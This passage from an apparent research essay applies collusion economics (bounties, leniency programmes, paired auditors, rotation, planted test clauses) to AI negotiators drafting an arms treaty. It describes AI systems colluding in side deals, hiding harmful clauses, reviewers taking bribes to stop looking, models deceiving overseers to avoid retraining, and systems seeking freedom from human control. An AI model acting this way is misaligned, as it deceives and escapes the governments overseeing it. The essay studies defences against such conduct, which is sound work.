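|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |

The two limits meet when transfer efficiency, k, is about 0.65. Above that, every bounty large enough to break a real side deal also makes fake side deals profitable.

The limits meet at k = F/(F + v), where v is the value of staying silent. Here that is 5/7.7, or about 0.65. Better audits raise this figure because they make silence worth less. With a detection probability of 0.5, v falls to 0.5, and a bounty can work for any k below 0.91. With a detection probability of 0.1, k has to be below about 0.51. With no penalty, no bounty works, because the negotiators lose nothing by staging a report.

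A heavier penalty can make silence harder to break, because whoever faces it will pay more to avoid being reported. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) identifies this problem where a manager may bribe the auditor who reports on him to shareholders. Here, if k is 0.6, raising the penalty from 5 to 8 raises the bounty needed to break silence from 7.3 to 7.7. But the bounty at which staged reports become profitable rises much further, from 8.3 to 13.3, so the heavier penalty still makes it easier to choose a bounty that works.

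Rules against transfers between negotiators can work without stopping every transfer. If they reduce k from 0.8 to 0.5, any bounty between about 6.6 and 10 will work, whereas no bounty works at 0.8. Governments could bar the negotiators from holding any office the treaty creates and from taking part in each other's later negotiations, since these are the most likely ways for one system to compensate another.

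They could also settle the open terms before the systems start on the annex. A concession on missiles can be a very efficient bribe if the recipient is the more loyal negotiator. Y's negotiator gained three times as much from the earlier concession of 7 units as X's negotiator lost, so k was effectively 3. If both negotiators have a loyalty weight of 0.1, k is 1, but a bribe worth 7.7 would require a concession of 77 units, which X's government would almost certainly notice.

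Laffont describes a model he wrote with Mathieu Meleu in which two agents supervise each other. If only one has something to hide, it must bribe the other to keep quiet and risk being caught. If both do, they can agree to keep quiet about each other, which takes only a single telephone call. Two negotiators could make the same agreement if each could make its silence conditional on the other's, and bounties offered to both might then fail.

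Laffont and Meleu's remedy is for the principal to ignore one agent's reports. In a treaty negotiation, this would mean that only X's negotiator could claim a bounty for reporting. Y's negotiator could then no longer offer its own silence in exchange for the other's, and would have to compensate X's negotiator in some less efficient way. One report is enough to expose the clause to both governments, but Y's government would have to trust X's to pass it on.

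It also matters who pays the bounty. If X rewarded Y's negotiator directly, Y could call it corruption of its representative, even if the report was true. To avoid this, each state could reward only its own system, or the two could set up a joint fund before the talks. In either case, the reward should depend on proof that both ministries can check, because a bounty for accusations alone would also reward false ones.

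### Cartels that confess

Competition authorities have used a similar method for decades. Under a leniency programme, a company that confesses to price-fixing and supplies evidence escapes some or all of its fine but usually receives no bounty. In the running example, a negotiator offered only an escape from the penalty would stay silent, because confessing would get it 0 and silence is worth 2.7.

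That changes once an investigation begins. If the chance of discovery rises from 0.3 to 0.7, silence is worth 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 5 = −1.7, and confessing becomes the better choice even without a reward. The French competition authority's study of its own programme fits this pattern. LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026) reports that reductions in fines were the strongest incentive to confess, closely followed by investigations, dawn raids and the perceived risk of detection. Mistrust among cartel members had only a moderate effect. Governments should therefore not count on mistrust alone to make two negotiators betray each other.

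A ministry could use this by announcing an audit and giving its negotiator a day to confess before the audit starts. But a negotiator that expects such a chance risks less by colluding. Sparing only the first negotiator to confess limits the problem, because the other still faces the penalty.

Field evidence suggests that leniency breaks up cartels. *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*, by Borrell, García and colleagues, uses the different dates on which the European Union and Spain introduced their programmes to separate the effect of leniency from other changes. It finds that leniency destabilised existing cartels and in the short run exposed the longer-lasting ones. An EU-funded project described by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, found that cartels formed after a leniency reform lasted on average 65 percent less time than those formed before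 it. But earlier work by Brenner found no significant change in duration after the EU first introduced leniency in 1996, so the details of a programme seem to matter a good deal.

All of these figures come from cartels that authorities caught, so they would not show whether leniency taught the others to hide better. Maximilian Andres, Lisa Bruttel and Jana Friedrichsen avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment, which the Berlin School of Economics describes in *The leniency rule revisited*. The researchers could observe successful cartels as well as failed ones. Participants played firms in fixed groups of three, set prices repeatedly and could talk freely about prices or anything else. Unlike earlier experiments, this one found that leniency did not reduce the formation of cartels. Negotiators also have legitimate reasons to talk all day, so the result is a reason not to rely on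 leniency alone.

Leniency also seems to need support from other methods of detecting cartels. Linklaters' *Leniency is back* cites OECD data in which leniency applications peak 12 to 14 years after a programme begins and then decline. The law firm suggests that authorities may have neglected other methods as they put more resources into leniency, and that cartels then felt less pressure to confess. According to Freshfields' *European Commission Says Leniency Returns*, the Commission now reports a recovery in applications, and it opened half of its current cartel cases on its own initiative.

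Confessing can also have bad consequences that the authority does not control. A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024* attributes a fall in leniency applications in many countries to costs and uncertainty, including lawsuits by the cartel's victims. The equivalent for an AI negotiator would be getting shut down as a precaution by the ministry it reported to.

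### Leaders who pay for broken promises

A government could also punish its negotiator for a disappointing treaty without proving that anyone colluded. In *Cooperating Through Leaders*, Levine, Modica and Rustichini (2022) study leaders who are penalized when their promises fail. Two groups can each cooperate or fight. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both fight. If only one fights, it gets more than 1 and the other gets less than 0. This example uses invented values of 3 and −2 for that case.

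Each group has a leader who shares its interests, and a "common leader" cares about the average of the two groups' interests. The leaders promise outcomes, and each group follows the leader whose promise sounds best. If the result falls short, the group punishes that leader. Without the common leader, the groups always fight. Adding her guarantees cooperation if she speaks last and her total penalty for disappointing both groups is large enough (above 1 with these values).

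The penalty matters even though the common leader wants peace. Suppose one group's leader promises his side a victory. She must then choose between a one-sided victory, worth 0.5 on average, and a fight, worth 0. If her total penalty is 0.6, she loses half of it for disappointing the defeated group and still gets 0.2, so she lets the aggressor win. If it is 2, the one-sided victory leaves her with −0.5, so she prefers the fight. The group leaders foresee this and stop promising victories.

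If all three leaders speak at once, penalties on the group leaders become important. With these values and a total penalty of 2 for the common leader, raising each group leader's penalty from 8 to 50 increases how often the groups cooperate from about 56 percent of the time to about 92 percent.

The group leaders in this model are loyal, so it doesn't show that penalties would stop two negotiators from colluding. But it suggests a useful rule, under which a ministry would make its negotiator state in advance what a treaty will be worth and penalise it if the treaty turns out worse. A negotiator that hid the clause at t = 1 and promised 50 would be penalised when the treaty delivered 10. To avoid this, it could promise only 30 and set t at 0.5, and the legislature would still approve. The rule therefore discourages a negotiator from hiding the clause but doesn't stop it from including a visible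 one. The penalty also comes only after the harm appears, and by then the ministry may have replaced the negotiator.

The common leader resembles a joint auditor who makes the final decision on the annex. Levine and colleagues give the example of Theodore Roosevelt, who helped Russia and Japan make peace in 1905. They doubt that the factions in a small civil war can do much damage to the United Nations' reputation. Two great powers could more easily punish an auditor that misled them, if the auditor wants to keep the job.

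### What an AI could lose or gain

F and R depend on how much the negotiator itself values what it would lose or gain, so a threat or reward works only if it affects something the negotiator's choices consistently favour. What that is depends on why the negotiator wanted the clause.

If an AI negotiator wants a role in settling disputes, losing authority is a natural penalty for collusion. A ministry could exclude it from future negotiations, or reward it with a wider role elsewhere if it reports a side deal. If training has taught it to get treaties signed, removal from talks would also be a loss, but only if it cares about treaties after the current one, and many systems may not.

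Replacement penalises a system that favours its own continued operation, but only weakly if a later version of the same model would pursue the same aims. Retraining can be a stronger threat because it could remove those aims. The Claude models that gave false labels to avoid losing behaviour they approved of acted as though retraining would be a loss. The threat of retraining is also dangerous because it gives a system that has done something wrong, or fears a false accusation, a strong reason to deceive its ministry.

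The easiest case is a clause that served the developer, because the ministry can fine a company.

Governments can also use rewards during training. If a developer runs thousands of mock negotiations and rewards the system for reporting side deals, it may later report them without expecting anything in return. A bounty instead leaves the system's aims unchanged and tries to make honesty serve them. Training would be better if it worked reliably, but the system might learn to report only the kinds of offer that appeared in the mock negotiations.

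### Promises to a machine

Some researchers want people to be able to make credible deals with AI systems. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider rewarding misaligned systems that reveal their aims or do useful work while still too weak to take over. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law should let AI systems own property and enforce contracts, so that they benefit from dealing peacefully with people.

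A bounty for reporting collusion works only if the AI system believes the government will pay it. Once a ministry has the evidence, it no longer needs the informant, and an AI system cannot sue for its reward. The promise would be easier to believe if a trustee held the reward from the start, or if the law required the ministry to pay.

Testing can make a real bounty harder to believe, because a ministry that runs a hundred mock negotiations with imaginary bounties teaches its system that such offers are usually false. The ministry could reserve a digitally signed message for genuine offers and never use it in a test, though the system would have to know about this policy and be able to check the signature.

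Some promises to AI systems would weaken the penalties. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A promise like this could make a system more likely to confess, but it would also make the threat of replacement a weaker deterrent against side deals.

The most serious objection to all of these incentives is that nobody knows what goals the system has. Scher and colleagues point out that developers cannot adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in conditions unlike its training. A ministry might therefore offer a reward that does not influence the system.

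How much this matters depends partly on k. If k is 0.6, the bounty must lie between 7.3 and 8.3. A bounty of 8 would fail if the system valued it 10 percent less than the ministry expected, and would make staged reports worthwhile if the system valued it 10 percent more. If k is 0.2, the range runs from 4.2 to 25, and a bounty of 10 would still work if the system valued it at half or twice what the ministry expected. Restricting transfers therefore reduces the minimum bounty and lets the bounty work when the ministry has only a rough idea of the system's aims.

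But the governments still need a rough idea of what a system wants. One that wants only to free itself from human control may value its side deal more than anything a government could safely offer. The governments would then have to rely on reducing what it can gain from the deal and on reviewers it cannot win over.

### Reducing what there is to gain

Governments could ban any clause that gives work, authority or income to the systems that drafted the treaty, to their copies and successors, or to the companies that made them. If this reduced the private gain in the running example from 10t to 2t, a negotiator would want the clause only if its loyalty weight were below 0.05, rather than below 0.25. A lawyer could check many such clauses without knowing the system's goals. The ban would miss a benefit that nobody recognised as one, such as a vague phrase that suits a negotiator trained to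 seek signatures.

Narrow mandates, such as having separate systems handle missiles and disputes, limit the damage from collusion more generally. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argues that the risk of collusion helps explain why large organisations run on impersonal rules and why people in the middle of a hierarchy use less discretion than their position allows. His evidence includes studies by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and told management little.

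Narrow mandates can also be a mistake. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) concludes that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent them from colluding with workers, if collusion reduces the organisation's total surplus and the colluders hide information from each other. Side deals do reduce total surplus, but two negotiators built on the same model might not hide information from each other.

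### Rotation

Tirole also warns that long relationships help people enforce secret bargains. He suggests this is one reason firms hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants from post to post. The same reasoning favours replacing AI negotiators often.

Rotation undermines other safeguards, though. The threat of losing future negotiations doesn't deter a system that knows it will leave after this treaty. If that threat was its only penalty, F falls to zero, and no bounty can work without also rewarding staged reports. A ministry that rotates its negotiators therefore needs a penalty that still applies in their next job, and it has to rotate between different models.

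### Models of different origin

Different models are less likely than copies of one model to share a private aim, to predict each other accurately or to overlook the same faults. For example, three reviewers that each miss a hidden clause 40 percent of the time will all miss it 6.4 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 40 percent of the time if they are copies that make the same mistakes.

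Models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text and their developers use similar methods. They can also collude with each other, as the mixed pairs in Zeng and Rudzicz's games showed. A ministry should measure how often its reviewers miss the same planted faults instead of assuming that reviewers from different companies are independent. It may also find that only one or two suppliers are secure enough to see a draft arms treaty.

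### Reviewers paid to find faults

A ministry could give one AI system the sole task of finding clauses that harm both states and reward it for each fault that people confirm. It would also need to penalize false claims. If the reviewer earns 1 point for a confirmed fault and loses 0.1 for a rejected claim, it gains on average by flagging any clause with more than a 9 percent chance of being harmful. If it loses 0.5 for a rejected claim, that threshold rises to 33 percent. A ministry with few human experts to check its claims would want the higher threshold, although the reviewer would then miss more faults.

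The negotiators may try to bribe the reviewer to stay silent. Each would lose 7.7 if the clause were exposed, so together they would offer up to 15.4. If k is 0.5, the reviewer would receive 7.7, so its reward for exposing the clause must be higher than 7.7.

A second reviewer makes bribery harder. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), a principal sends two supervisors who could both take bribes. If their reports differ, the principal rewards the one with proof and punishes the other. The agent has to bribe both, so each can get at most half of what the agent is protecting. If the reward and the punishment both exceed this half, each supervisor will tell the truth, whatever the other does. In the treaty example, each of two reviewers could receive at most 3.85 instead of 7.7. Kofman and Lawarrée also cap the reward at the value of the agent's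 secret so that nobody gains by staging an exposure.

Two full reviews may cost too much, but the principal can still prevent collusion by sending the second supervisor only some of the time. This works if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that he is second and keeps the agent from knowing whether it has done so. A supervisor who knows he is second can safely collect a reward by exposing the first, so he demands a larger bribe. The agent has already paid the first supervisor and does not know how much the second will want, so bribery is no longer profitable. If the principal always or never reveals the order, collusion survives.

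The scheme breaks down if the supervisors can communicate, and repetition makes collusion more likely. A large organisation may be able to keep human inspectors apart. But two copies of one AI reviewer could predict each other's reports without communicating, so reviewers need different origins at least as much as negotiators do.

A reviewer may also join the side deal before it has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between a supervisor who hides what he has found and one who accepts payment to stop looking. An AI reviewer that stopped looking could still produce a long and plausible report. To catch it, people could plant ten harmful clauses in the draft. A diligent reviewer that finds 90 percent of such clauses would report about nine, while one that wasn't looking would report none. But a reviewer that recognised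 the planted clauses could report those and ignore the negotiators' own harmful clause, so the planted ones need to closely resemble the negotiators' drafting.

Some reviews should therefore go to people the negotiators probably can't bribe. In their 1993 model, Kofman and Lawarrée compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but honest. They find that the best contract may use external audits at random. A ministry could have AI systems read every annex and human experts read a few chosen at random. The experts should work from the treaty text, not the AI reviewers' summaries, or their conclusions may depend on the systems they are supposed to check.
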